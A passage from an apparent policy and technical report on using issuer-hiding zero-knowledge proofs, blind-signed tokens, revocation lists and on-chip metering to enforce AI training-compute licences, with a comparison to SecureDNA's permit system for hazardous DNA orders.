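In the toy certificate chain, the provider cubed the licence's signature, 28, and divided by 55, from the South Korean key, which left the licence's fingerprint, 7. A circuit can't divide, so the buyer does the divisions itself and supplies the quotients and remainders:

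1. 28 × 28 = 14 × 55 + 14
2. 14 × 28 = 7 × 55 + 7
3. (55 − 51) × (55 − 55) × (55 − 69) = 0

The first two equations check the signature. The third shows that the issuer's key is on the accepted list, shortened here to 51, 55 and 69, because the product is zero only if the key matches one of the three. The provider knows the list, but the buyer keeps secret the signature, quotients, remainders and issuer's key. Further equations compute the 7 by hashing the licence.

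To check the licence's ceiling, the buyer subtracts the required figure from it and writes the difference in binary, using a limited number of digits. Each digit b must satisfy b × b = b, which is true only of 0 and 1. If the ceiling were too low, the difference would be negative and the buyer couldn't write it this way.

Real circuits are much larger. *Crescent* (Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha, 2024) needed about 1.6 million equations for a two-kilobyte credential with an RSA signature. The signature took up only 250,000 of them. Hashing took up roughly a million, because SHA-256 works on individual bits and a circuit has to treat each bit as a separate number.

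Crescent uses a proof system called Groth16, which combines all the equations into one equation between polynomials. If every original equation holds, the combined equation is true at every point. If even one fails, the combined equation is true at most at about 3 million of roughly 10^76 points. So the buyer only has to show that it holds at one random point, as long as the buyer doesn't know which one.

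This is why Groth16 needs a *trusted setup*. Somebody picks the point, publishes it in disguised form and deletes the original. Anyone who kept the original could fake a proof for a licence that doesn't exist. The five governments could run the setup together, each contributing a secret, and it would be safe if at least one of them deleted its secret. As Paquin and colleagues note, even someone who knew the secret point couldn't link a user's proofs. A bad setup would therefore be a greater threat to the governments relying on the proofs than to the buyer's privacy.

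### From tens of seconds to about one

*Cinderella* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that replaces X.509 certificate chains with proofs. Users describe a certificate field by field in a template, which a compiler turns into a program and then a circuit. The researchers tested the system on real certificates, for web connections and for online voting with Estonian identity cards. Each proof was 288 bytes, compared with 1 to 3 kilobytes for a single certificate, but took tens of seconds to make.

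*Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) described a working proof for an X.509 chain, but the proof could not handle every type of national identity card and electronic passport. The software available for a single user's device could handle circuits of up to about 4 million gates, or basic steps, and took more than an hour at that size.

*zk-creds*, released in 2022 by Rosenberg, White and colleagues, moves the slow work to the start. As Mohnblatt explains in *Paper Speedrun*, the holder proves once that it meets the conditions for a credential, and the issuer adds a commitment to a public list. After that, the holder only has to prove that one of the commitments on the list is its own. This takes about 150 milliseconds.

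The five authorities could use such a list for licences. Its operator would have a similar role to the re-signing agency described earlier, but could check a proof instead of reading the licence, so the operator wouldn't have to learn who issued it. Somebody would still have to run the list, though, and Paquin and colleagues argue that a system is easier to deploy if it doesn't need new infrastructure.

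Crescent, from December 2024, needs no list. The holder takes 19 seconds to make one Groth16 proof about a company log-in credential, then about 29 milliseconds to disguise it afresh for each use. A small additional proof covers time-dependent checks, such as whether the credential has expired. In the running example, the buyer could make the slow proof when it received the licence, and weekly checks during training would take almost no time.

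The same month, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google published a different approach for credentials signed with ECDSA, a common alternative to RSA. Their system, Longfellow, has no trusted setup. The buyer arranges its secret numbers in a table and adds redundancy, so that an error anywhere spreads to many columns. It commits to the table with hashes and then opens 140 randomly chosen columns. Random masks keep these columns from revealing any secrets.

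According to a review of the protocol by Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, an invalid table can pass in at most about four-sevenths of its columns. The chance that it passes in all 140 is therefore about

(4/7)^140 ≈ 1 in 10^34.

The table below compares the systems' performance. Paquin and colleagues measured Crescent on a six-core computer from 2017. Longfellow's figures are for phones and come from *Longfellow*, a profile on a website about identity and privacy.

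| System | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Size | Trusted setup? | Could a quantum computer fake a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinderella | Tens of seconds | – | 288 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| zk-creds | Tens of seconds once, then 150 ms | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Crescent, company log-in (RSA) | 19 s once, then 29 ms | 12 ms | 987 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Crescent, driving licence (ECDSA) | 150 s once, then 43 ms | 19 ms | 1,727 bytes | Yes | Yes |
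| Longfellow, identity document (ECDSA) | 1.2 s each time | 0.7 s | About 300 KB | No | Not by any known method |

The 150 seconds includes 129 seconds of preparation that Paquin and colleagues call highly inefficient. They expect to cut the total to about 35 seconds.

### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer that could fake a Crescent proof could also forge the RSA or ECDSA signature on the licence itself. Longfellow's quantum resistance therefore matters only once the authorities have replaced those signatures, which they may need to do soon. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts that Google's researchers concluded the first quantum computers able to break elliptic-curve keys, the kind ECDSA uses, could do so in as little as nine minutes.

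Switching to quantum-resistant signatures would be easier with proofs over ordinary certificates than with BBS credentials. The authorities could adopt any standard quantum-resistant signature, and somebody would write a new circuit for it. BBS relies on elliptic curves, which don't resist quantum computers, so a licensing system built on it would need a different kind of credential.

Like a proof in Katz and Sefranek's scheme, a Crescent proof still hides the prover's secrets if the provider stores it and later gets a quantum computer. Longfellow's guarantee is a little weaker. Cascudo and colleagues explain that proofs of this type can't be fully zero-knowledge against someone with unlimited computing power, but that such a person still couldn't tell which of two valid secrets the prover used. That is enough to hide the issuer, because a South Korean licence and an otherwise identical Canadian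 one are both valid secrets for the same statement.

### Most existing systems show the issuer

Crescent and Longfellow hide most of a credential, but the verifier needs the issuer's public key to check the proof. They protect a person from being tracked among many others with the same issuer, and revealing the issuer doesn't weaken that protection. In one of Crescent's demonstrations, an employee proves to a mental health service where they work, so the service has to know which employer signed the credential.

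Longfellow is also the system closest to wide use. Google announced that it would build zero-knowledge proofs into Google Wallet, with the dating app Bumble as a partner for age checks. The German savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, announced an age-verification service with Google on 1 July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). Google released the code two days later.

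The European Union's age-verification specification, *ANNEX B*, includes Frigo and shelat's scheme as an experimental feature and calls it the most promising of five candidates because it works with existing credentials. The specification lists the issuer's key among the public inputs, so if each EU member state issued proofs of age under its own key, a website would learn which country had issued a visitor's proof.

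Frigo and shelat's design is not yet an internet standard. They submitted a new draft, *Longfellow ZK*, in July 2026 after the previous one had lapsed, and it expires on 23 January 2027. Research on X.509 proofs also continues, for example in *zk-X509* (2026) and *Anastasia* (Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025). *Anastasia* applies Cinderella's idea to certificates that show where a device keeps its keys.

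To hide the issuer, a designer would make the issuer's key one of the buyer's secret numbers and add an equation like the third one in the toy circuit. With five authorities, this would add very little to a circuit of 1.6 million equations. *ZKAttest* (Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram, 2021) comes closest to what a licence check would need. It describes a proof that checks an ordinary ECDSA signature against a public key that stays inside a commitment, and shows how to turn that proof into a ring signature that works with existing keys.

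Publishing a list of authorities' keys also shortens the chain by making the authority's certificate unnecessary. If the provider accepted only the common body's root key, the circuit would also have to hash that certificate and check a second signature, roughly doubling the circuit's size.

The circuit could still reveal the issuer if the authorities' certificates differed. A sample template in the Cinderella slides hard-codes one certificate authority's name, so choosing that template would reveal the issuer before the provider saw any proof. Paquin and colleagues say that issuers can share a Crescent circuit if they use the same signing algorithm and their credentials contain the required fields. If South Korea signed with ECDSA and the other four with RSA, a provider could identify a South Korean licence from the circuit.

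One remedy is a larger circuit that can check both kinds of signature without revealing which one it checked. Supporting ECDSA would add about 2 million equations to the circuit, by Crescent's figures. The authorities could instead agree on one algorithm and one layout, but then some would have to change their signing systems after all.

### The parallel with passports

Electronic passports present a similar problem. The chip holds the traveller's details, which the issuing state signs with a key that it has certified under its national key. The UN's civil aviation agency publishes a list of national keys, which would serve as the accepted set. A traveller could use the method above to prove that a state on the list issued the passport, and that its holder is over 18, without revealing which state it was.

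Zk-creds uses passports only as supporting documents when someone applies for a credential, and the holder's later proofs concern the new credential. Any system's claim to hide the country can be checked against the proof's public inputs. If the verifier has to supply one country's key, it can tell which country is involved, however little else the proof reveals. Supplying only the whole list of keys avoids that leak.

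A well-designed passport proof could still narrow down the country. States sign passports with different algorithms, so a system with a separate circuit for each algorithm would show which group of states the passport came from. The passport's text also includes the issuing state and the holder's nationality, both of which the holder would have to keep hidden.

Another weakness is that passport data can be copied. A hotel that has read the chip may keep its data, and on many passports that data alone would be enough to make a proof. Rosenberg and colleagues use an extra random number to resist cloning. Existing passports don't contain one, which is part of their case for issuing a new credential. A training-compute licence is better protected because the buyer must also sign the provider's challenge.

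### Why the circuit matters more than the clock

The rental in the running example comes to about 69 million chip-hours, or $138 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If all 30,000 chips stood idle for 30 seconds while the buyer made a Crescent-style proof, the delay would cost $500. In practice the buyer would make the proof before the rental began. A Longfellow proof is 300 kilobytes, which might annoy a phone user with a weak signal but would make no difference here.

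An error in the circuit could cost far more, because it might let an unlicensed buyer through. The toy circuit already has one. Circuits keep only the remainders on division by a large prime, say 10,007. Suppose a cheat invents a licence with the fingerprint 9 and claims that its signature is 1. The real check would fail, since 1^3 is 1 and not 9. But the cheat can fill in the two signature equations like this:

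1. 1 × 1 = 0 × 55 + 1
2. 1 × 1 = 6,186 × 55 + 9

The right-hand side of the second equation is 340,239, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10,007, so the circuit accepts it. An honest buyer's quotient is always less than 55, so the designer has to add equations that limit the quotients to that range. Honest buyers would never notice if those equations were missing. Leaving out the third equation, the one for the list, would be even worse, because a buyer could then create its own key and sign its own licence.

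Google found a flaw of this kind in Longfellow. The circuit has a fixed size, so a short document leaves extra bytes after its end. Google explains that the circuit didn't constrain those bytes, and the prover could make it read a field from them. A buyer with a licence for 10^25 FLOP could have written "10^26" after the signed text and made the circuit read the ceiling from there. The signature would still have been valid. Version 0.8.4 requires the extra bytes to be zero and rejects any position outside the signed text.

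Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists 13 other issues, two of high severity, from an outside review by the security company that took 4.6 weeks of work. One of these was that the software didn't check a circuit's identifier when loading the circuit. The later review by Cascudo and colleagues found the protocol sound but didn't examine the code. That review has "independent" in its title, but three of the four reviewers work for Ligero Inc., and two of those three helped invent Ligero, the proof system Longfellow builds on.

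In April 2026, Trail of Bits showed that such errors can allow a convincing false proof. Two weeks earlier, Google's quantum researchers had published a zero-knowledge proof that they had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys, without revealing the circuit. Trail of Bits had no such circuit, but it exploited bugs in Google's proving code to produce a proof that it had a much better one. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stand.

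A provider that doubted an ordinary certificate could call the issuing authority to check the licence. If the issuer is hidden, the provider has only the proof, and it can't tell a valid proof from a false one that exploits an error in the circuit. The governments could require two proofs, from circuits that separate teams had written in different proof systems, so that a cheat would need to find a flaw in both. The second proof would take the buyer perhaps another minute of computing time on a 96-day run.

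## Revocation, lending and counting compute across providers

Suppose a buyer with a licence for 10^26 FLOP rents chips from three providers and plans to use 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP at each. Every provider receives a valid proof that an accepted authority signed the licence, that it is still in force and that its ceiling is high enough for the job. All three proofs are correct, and the buyer trains with

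3 × 0.6 × 10^26 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is 80% more than the licence allows.

An ordinary certificate has the same weakness, but issuer hiding makes it harder to fix. With an ordinary certificate, each provider could report its sale to the South Korean authority, which would add up the reports and notice the excess. With issuer hiding, a provider doesn't know which authority to report to.

### How a buyer can divide a run

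The easiest way to split the run is to use the providers one after another. The buyer trains on 30,000 chips at the first provider for 58 days, copies the partly trained model to the second and continues there, then does the same at the third, for a total of 174 days. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) call such tactics compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below reporting limits. They consider sequential splitting the most straightforward version because only the logistics change.

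Using all three providers at once is harder, because their chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods often cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups had already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The chips training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, but a buyer linking three large data centres could afford far better connections.

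*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a well-chosen compute threshold could force an evader to use more than ten providers, and that finding that many with enough chips would be difficult. For example, if training above 10^25 FLOP requires a licence, an unlicensed company would have to spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. But a company that already has a licence can exceed the licence's compute ceiling by using only two providers.

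Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, which would group them by customer. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest examining every job above about 10^24. The body would add up jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, then flag the customer for inspection if the total passed the limit. The method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, because the jobs would exchange little data. A licence could avoid this weakness by applying its ceiling to everything the buyer trains under it. The central body would then add up all the jobs without working out which ones belonged to the same model.

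The body still has to recognise the same buyer at different providers. Since the providers know the buyer's name, they could keep a shared register of names and amounts of compute, like the records some countries use to stop people buying too much of a medicine from several pharmacies. This would catch the buyer in the example without revealing the issuer. But whoever ran the register would know the buyer and size of every large training run, which providers and buyers would both rather keep private.

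### Single-use tokens

The authority could instead divide the allowance into 100 digital tokens, each worth 10^24 FLOP, which the buyer can spend only once:

1. The buyer makes up 100 long random serial numbers.
2. The authority signs each one without seeing it, and stops at 100.
3. To rent 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of compute, the buyer gives the first provider 60 tokens.
4. The provider checks the signatures and looks up the serial numbers on a list that all providers share. If none is there, it adds all 60 and rents out the chips.
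5. The second provider also wants 60 tokens, but the buyer has only 40 left. If it tries to reuse 20 of the old ones, the provider finds them on the list and refuses.

Step 2 uses a *blind signature*. Suppose a serial number is 9 and the South Korean authority uses its toy key, (55, 3). The buyer picks a random number, 2, and multiplies the serial number by its cube to get 9 × 8 = 72, which leaves 17 when divided by 55. The authority signs the 17 with its private key and gets 8. The buyer divides this by the random number to get 8 ÷ 2 = 4, which is a valid signature on the 9 because 4^3 = 64 leaves 9 when divided by 55.

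The authority has seen only the 17 and the 8. A serial number of 7 with a random number of 16 would also have produced 17, so the authority can't recognise the token when it later appears on the list. Without blinding, the authority could look up its licensee's serial numbers and see when, and perhaps where, the buyer was training.

*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) fully specifies the method, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented for untraceable payments. Ordinary software for a common type of RSA signature can check the resulting signatures. The specification is informational rather than a proposed internet standard.

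Because the authority can't see what it signs, it can't write a value or an expiry date into a token. It would need a separate key for each combination of value and validity period, for example one used only to sign tokens worth 10^24 FLOP for use in the first quarter of 2027.

The provider doesn't have to collect all the tokens at the start. The 30,000 chips in the running example perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they use up one token in

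10^24 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 83,000 seconds,

or about 23 hours. If the buyer pays one token at a time, it doesn't lose dozens of tokens when a run ends early. Refunds would be awkward because a spent token stays on the list. The authority would have to issue a replacement, and would want evidence from the provider, which would reveal where the buyer had been training.

### Who keeps the list

The governments' common body could run the list, or the providers could set up a company to do it. The operator would see each serial number, when it arrived and which provider sent it, but not the buyer's name. If a provider submitted 60 serial numbers at once, the operator would learn that someone had just rented 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of compute there. If one arrived every 23 hours, the operator could work out the size of the cluster. With only a few dozen licence holders in the world, it might well guess which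 of them was using it.

*Aegon* (2026), a proposal for licensing online content to AI companies, has a similar central record. A trusted broker issues the tokens and keeps an append-only ledger that outside auditors check. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who took over the broker could falsify the tokens and the ledger. Compute tokens would be safer if the list operator couldn't sign them. A dishonest operator could still delete serial numbers, letting a friend spend tokens twice, but it couldn't create new tokens. Publishing a daily hash of the list would make deletions easy to discover.

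The list also has to update immediately and stay online. If it were updated only once a day, the buyer could spend the same token at all three providers on the same morning. If it went offline, providers would have to either accept tokens unchecked or stop the run. Stopping the run would leave 30,000 chips idle, which at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1.44 million a day.

### Hiding who signed the tokens

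South Korea's signature on a token would reveal the issuer, just as it would on a licence. The buyer can hide the signature in the same way, by showing only the token's serial number and proving that one of the five authorities signed the token. Even if each proof took 19 seconds, as Crescent's slow first step does for a log-in credential, 60 proofs would take 19 minutes.

Another way is to set up a common token office with a single key. The buyer shows the office an issuer-hiding proof of its licence, and the office blindly signs 100 tokens. Every provider checks them with the office's key. The office learns that the buyer has a licence but not who issued it, and it can't tell where the buyer spends the tokens. The office must make sure nobody exchanges the same licence twice.

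Hidden signers could also sign too many tokens. If South Korea signed 1,000 tokens for a favoured company instead of 100, no provider would notice, and nobody could trace the extra tokens to South Korea. The authorities could publish the total number of tokens they had signed and compare it with the number spent, but this would reveal cheating only if the spent tokens exceeded the published total. The token office would avoid this problem by limiting each buyer to the ceiling in its licence.

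### One number for each licence

A buyer can also use cryptography to derive a number from its licence, and this number is the same at every provider. In the toy zero-knowledge proof, the buyer's secret was 8. Suppose the governments publish the number 4 for use in 2027. The buyer computes 4^8 = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and proves that it used the secret belonging to its licence. The 9 identifies the licence throughout the year without revealing the buyer's name or the issuer.

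The first provider reports the number 9 to a shared counter, together with the ceiling and the 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP it has sold. When the second provider asks for another 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the counter shows that only 0.4 × 10^26 is left. The 9 could also serve as the customer identifier that Seferis and Fist need.

For 2028 the governments publish a different number, say 6, and the buyer's identifier changes to 18. In a real system, nobody could match the two years' identifiers without the buyer's secret. The authority knows the buyer's public key but not the secret, so it can't compute the identifier to follow its own licensee either.

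| | Register of names | One number per licence | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can connect | All of a named buyer's rentals | All the rentals under one unnamed licence | Nothing, except through timing |
| Can it record any amount and give refunds? | Yes | Yes | Only in whole tokens, and refunds need new ones |
| Does it notice a buyer with two licences? | Yes | No | No |

A multinational with subsidiaries in Canada and France could get a licence for 10^26 FLOP from each country and use both to train one model. The compute counted against each licence would stay within its ceiling, and providers couldn't see that the licences came from different governments. The authorities could prevent this by comparing their lists of applicants before granting a licence, without revealing anything to the providers.

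For buyers that already give their names to every provider, one number per licence seems better than tokens. It is simpler, and the main additional loss of privacy is that the counter's operator can link all the rentals made under one licence.

### Withdrawing a licence without naming the issuer

A provider can't ask the issuer whether a licence is still valid without knowing who issued it. The buyer could ask instead and pass on the answer, but if South Korea had issued the licence, its signature on the answer would reveal that.

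Short-lived licences need no separate revocation check. The authority gives the buyer a new licence every week and revokes permission by not issuing the next one. A withdrawn licence could therefore remain usable for up to seven days. All the authorities would have to renew on the same schedule, because if only South Korea renewed on Thursdays, a licence that always ended on a Thursday would reveal its issuer. A technical failure at the authority could also stop a lawful run. Tokens would need similar treatment, because an authority can't identify, and so can't cancel, a token it signed blindly. It could give the buyer eight tokens a week instead of 100 at once.

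A **common revocation list** combines the withdrawals of all five authorities, so the buyer doesn't reveal its issuer by choosing a list. The buyer can prove that its licence isn't on the list, without revealing the licence number, by showing that the number falls between two neighbouring entries. Suppose the withdrawn licences are numbers 12, 40 and 77, and the buyer's is 53. The list's operator signs each pair of neighbouring entries, and the buyer proves in zero knowledge that it knows a signed pair with its own number in between. The provider learns neither the licence number nor which pair the buyer used.

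A **cryptographic accumulator** compresses a set of valid licences into one number. Suppose there are two licences, numbered 3 and 5. The list's operator computes 2^(3 × 5) = 32,768, divides by 77 and publishes the remainder, 43. The holder of licence 5 gets the number 8, called a witness, because 8^5 is also 32,768. The holder of licence 3 gets 32, because 32^3 is 32,768 too. Each can prove in zero knowledge that it knows a licence number and a witness such that raising the witness to the power of the licence number and dividing by 77 leaves 43.

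To withdraw licence 5, the operator publishes a new value, 2^3 = 8. The holder of licence 3 changes its witness to 2, since 2^3 = 8. No whole number raised to the fifth power leaves 8 when divided by 77, so licence 5 no longer works. (With numbers of realistic size, a suitable witness might exist, but nobody could find it without knowing how to factor the large number that replaces 77.)

| Method | Longest delay | What it can leak |
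|---|---|---|
| Weekly licences | 7 days | The authority learns each week that the buyer is still active, and an unusual renewal day points to the issuer |
| Common list, updated daily | 1 day after the operator hears of the withdrawal | If the buyer shows its licence number instead of proving a gap, providers can match its rentals |
| Accumulator, updated daily | 1 day after the operator hears of the withdrawal | A buyer that asks the operator for a new witness reveals that it is active |

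These delays assume that the provider repeats its check as often as the authorities update their information. Buyers can avoid the accumulator's leak by downloading every change and updating their own witnesses. The accumulator's proof stays short however many licences there are, which is useful for millions of identity cards but hardly matters for a few dozen compute licences. At that scale, a common list with daily updates looks like the best choice. To stop a dangerous run within the hour, an authority would have to ask the common body to send every provider an urgent notice.

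### Lending a licence

A buyer could give its private key to an unlicensed company, which could then answer a provider's challenges as if it were the buyer. To prevent this, the authority can require the buyer to keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that signs challenges but never releases the key. The device can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that it created the key. *Aegon* uses Android's version of this to show that a phone's key is stored in hardware. The buyer should give the attestation to the authority when applying for a licence, and not to the provider, because the type of device would reveal which government issued the licence if only one authority approves it.

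The tokens have to be tied to the same key, or the buyer could sell its spare ones. Each serial number could include a hidden copy of the buyer's public key, and the buyer would have to prove this before the authority signed.

These measures stop a company from copying the key, but they don't stop a licensed company from training a model for someone else, like the Singapore start-up in the export-control example. An unlicensed developer could pay a licensed laboratory to run its code and hand over the finished model. The laboratory would answer every challenge with its own device and stay below its ceiling, so it would pass all the provider's checks.

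Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule requiring companies to disclose their ultimate owners, in force from January 2024, would help expose buyers that split their purchases among related firms. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a complete ownership register would not link the laboratory in this example to the developer, which is its client and not its owner. The authority is better placed than the provider to find such an arrangement because it has read the application and can inspect contracts, ask who is paying and compare the finished model with the one it approved. Egan and Heim also suggested that a government enforcement team could spot-check companies seeking large amounts of compute.

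### Chips that count their own work

The methods described so far rely on the provider to measure the buyer's use honestly. With the offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, the chip itself would measure use. In the running example, each of the 30,000 chips would get an allowance of about 3.3 × 10^21 operations.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) explains how to stop operators from forging or reusing such licences. The chip checks the licence against a public key stored in memory that the chip's owner can't change. The licence names the chip's device number, so an operator can't load it onto a second chip. It also carries a serial number that rises with each new licence, so the operator can't load an old one again.

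If every chip had a meter, the authority could fix the three-provider example by issuing allowances for specific chips, which would add up to 10^26 wherever the chips were. But the authority would have to know the device numbers, and from those it could identify the buyer's provider. The provider would also see whose key signed the licence. The common body could solve both problems by signing the chip licences itself after the provider handed in the buyer's tokens.

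O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for having the meter count clock cycles instead of operations, because cycles are easier to track securely. But a buyer whose chips spent half their time waiting for data would then use up its allowance after much less training.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, another proposal from 2025, would attach the count to the model instead. A secure processor beside each chip would add a receipt to every intermediate result, recording the computation used to produce it. When the buyer moved its partly trained model to the second provider, the receipt would show that training had already used 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chips there could stop after another 0.4 × 10^26. The processors have to track where each result came from to avoid counting the same work twice.

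In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a cross-check on such records. Each certificate would state how many chip-hours a job had used, and an inspector would compare their sum with the total expected from the number of chips in the data centre. If 30,000 chips had run for 96 days, the certificates should add up to about 69 million chip-hours. A total of 50 million would leave 19 million unaccounted for. The check works even if the operator chooses which certificates to show, because leaving one out creates a gap. But Baker and colleagues also say that security features inside chips pose unsolved technical problems, and that insecure chips may need replacing.

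*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering and chip-enforced licences as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2027, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and 2035. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. They might be good enough where the provider cooperates and only the buyer is suspected.

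### Proving how much compute a run used

A buyer could also prove its total after the fact, or as training goes on, with existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint from June 2026, set out a design:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to a model design, a dataset and the model's starting weights, along with a limit on total FLOP.
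2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Independent devices record the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks some steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves in zero knowledge that the published results follow from the committed design.
4. Each proof adds the step's FLOP to a running total. No valid proof exists once the total passes the limit.

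The auditor never sees the design. Extra traffic would reveal that a developer had secretly trained for more steps. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had declared, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would expose it with a probability of 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $3 million to $14 million for the $138 million example run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, since the developer must be able to reproduce any step. The proofs cost much less. For a run about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that auditing the compute limit alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

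In the team's tests on eight chips with a model of 7 billion parameters, repeatable arithmetic caused a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%. The team calculated the overhead of the proofs but didn't measure it. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of this kind for the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates how to change the weights, even for a model with a million parameters. The team calls this the riskiest of 13 open problems and says that failing to solve it would mean redesigning the protocol, so its estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept seems optimistic. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, and many leading models rely on both.

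Training across several data centres is another open problem, so the design wouldn't yet catch the buyer with three providers. It could show that each of the three runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but not that their total did. For sequential runs, the governments could require every run to start from either random weights or the final weights of an earlier proven run, and carry over the running total of compute. The recording devices would also need a neutral owner, because if the South Korean authority installed its own device in a French data centre, the provider would know who had issued the licence.

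The published commitment might help against front companies. The authority could put a hash of the approved design and dataset into the licence, and the buyer could prove that its run matched that design and dataset. This would stop an unlicensed developer from sending its own code to a licensed laboratory to run, though the developer could still pay the laboratory for a copy of the approved model.

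## Permits to order hazardous DNA

In at least one existing system, sellers check a cryptographic permit before supplying something dangerous. SecureDNA, which a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, screens orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory orders DNA by sending its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that builds the molecule. Someone could order parts of a deadly virus this way, so companies that use SecureDNA compare each order with a secret database of hazardous sequences and refuse any that match.

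Some laboratories may lawfully order DNA that the screening blocks. In the UK, for example, a laboratory needs a licence to possess certain animal pathogens or DNA that could produce them, according to the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. A licensed laboratory's order for such DNA could still match the hazard database.

Exemptions are mainly for these customers and are rarely needed to correct mistakes. In an early description of the project, SecureDNA predicted that chance matches would block about one harmless order in all of 2030. Under the same description, governments or institutions would issue certificates to accompany orders. SecureDNA's *Challenge*, another early page, proposes that each certificate list the organisms a laboratory's biosafety committee has approved.

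### How an exemption works

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues give the fullest account of the finished system in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, a security review they presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026.

Exemptions use a certificate chain. The SecureDNA Foundation holds the root key and decides who gets a certificate to issue permits. The issuer is a biosafety officer, the person responsible for the safe handling of dangerous organisms at an institution. The officer signs a permit, which the software calls an exemption-list token. It contains:

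- the sequences that the laboratory may order
- an identifier for a small device that generates one-time passcodes
- the officer's name, email address and public key
- a start date and an end date
- a random number that identifies the permit.

The permit can also include a public key for the laboratory, which can then issue narrower permits covering some of the same sequences. An order goes through these steps:

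1. The laboratory sends the DNA company the sequence it wants, the permit and a fresh passcode from the device.
2. The company converts the ordered sequence, and every sequence on the permit, into coded fingerprints with the help of several computers called keyservers.
3. It sends the fingerprints, the permit and the passcode to the server that holds the hazard database.
4. The database server asks a separate authentication service whether the passcode is correct for that device.
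5. If it is, the database server checks whether the ordered sequence is a hazard and, if so, whether the permit covers it. The company fills or refuses the order accordingly.

The system also emails the biosafety officer whenever it processes the permit.

| Who | Learns the sequence ordered? | Learns the laboratory? | Learns the issuer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keyservers | No | No | No |
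| Database operator | Partly, if the order is exempt | Probably | Yes |
| Authentication service | No | Perhaps, from the device | No |

SecureDNA therefore doesn't hide the issuer from the seller. The issuer's name can also reveal which laboratory is ordering, because a biosafety officer usually works at the same university or company. A database operator that sees an officer's email address can guess the institution, much as a cloud provider could guess a buyer's country from the name of its licensing authority.

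### Hiding the order instead of the issuer

SecureDNA's main privacy feature hides the ordered sequence, which may be a trade secret, from the screening service. The DNA company still has to read the sequence to make the molecule.

Suppose the sequence's fingerprint is 3 and the keyservers' secret key is 4. All remainders are from division by 23, as in the earlier toy proofs.

1. The company picks a random number, 5, and sends the keyservers the remainder of 3^5 = 243, which is 13.
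2. The keyservers raise this to the power of their key. 13^4 = 28,561, which leaves 18.
3. The company undoes its random number by raising 18 to the power of 9, which leaves 12. (The 9 cancels the 5 because 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11, and these powers repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The company sends the 12 to the database server, which stores its hazards in the same form. A hazard with the fingerprint 3 would appear there as 3^4 = 81, which also leaves 12, so the order matches.

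The keyservers received only the 13. A sequence with the fingerprint 2 would also have produced 13 if the company had picked 7, since 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The database operator saw the 12 but can't work back to the 3 without the key. In the real system, each keyserver has only a share of the key, so none could do the calculation alone.

Sherman and colleagues consider this part of the system solid. It would keep orders secret from the screening service even if the internet connection's encryption failed. But it doesn't conceal who is ordering or who issued the permit, and an exemption appears to weaken the secrecy of the order itself. The database server receives a copy of the permit, which lists its sequences in readable form, so when an order is exempt, the server's operator can tell that it is for one of the listed sequences.

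### What the security review found

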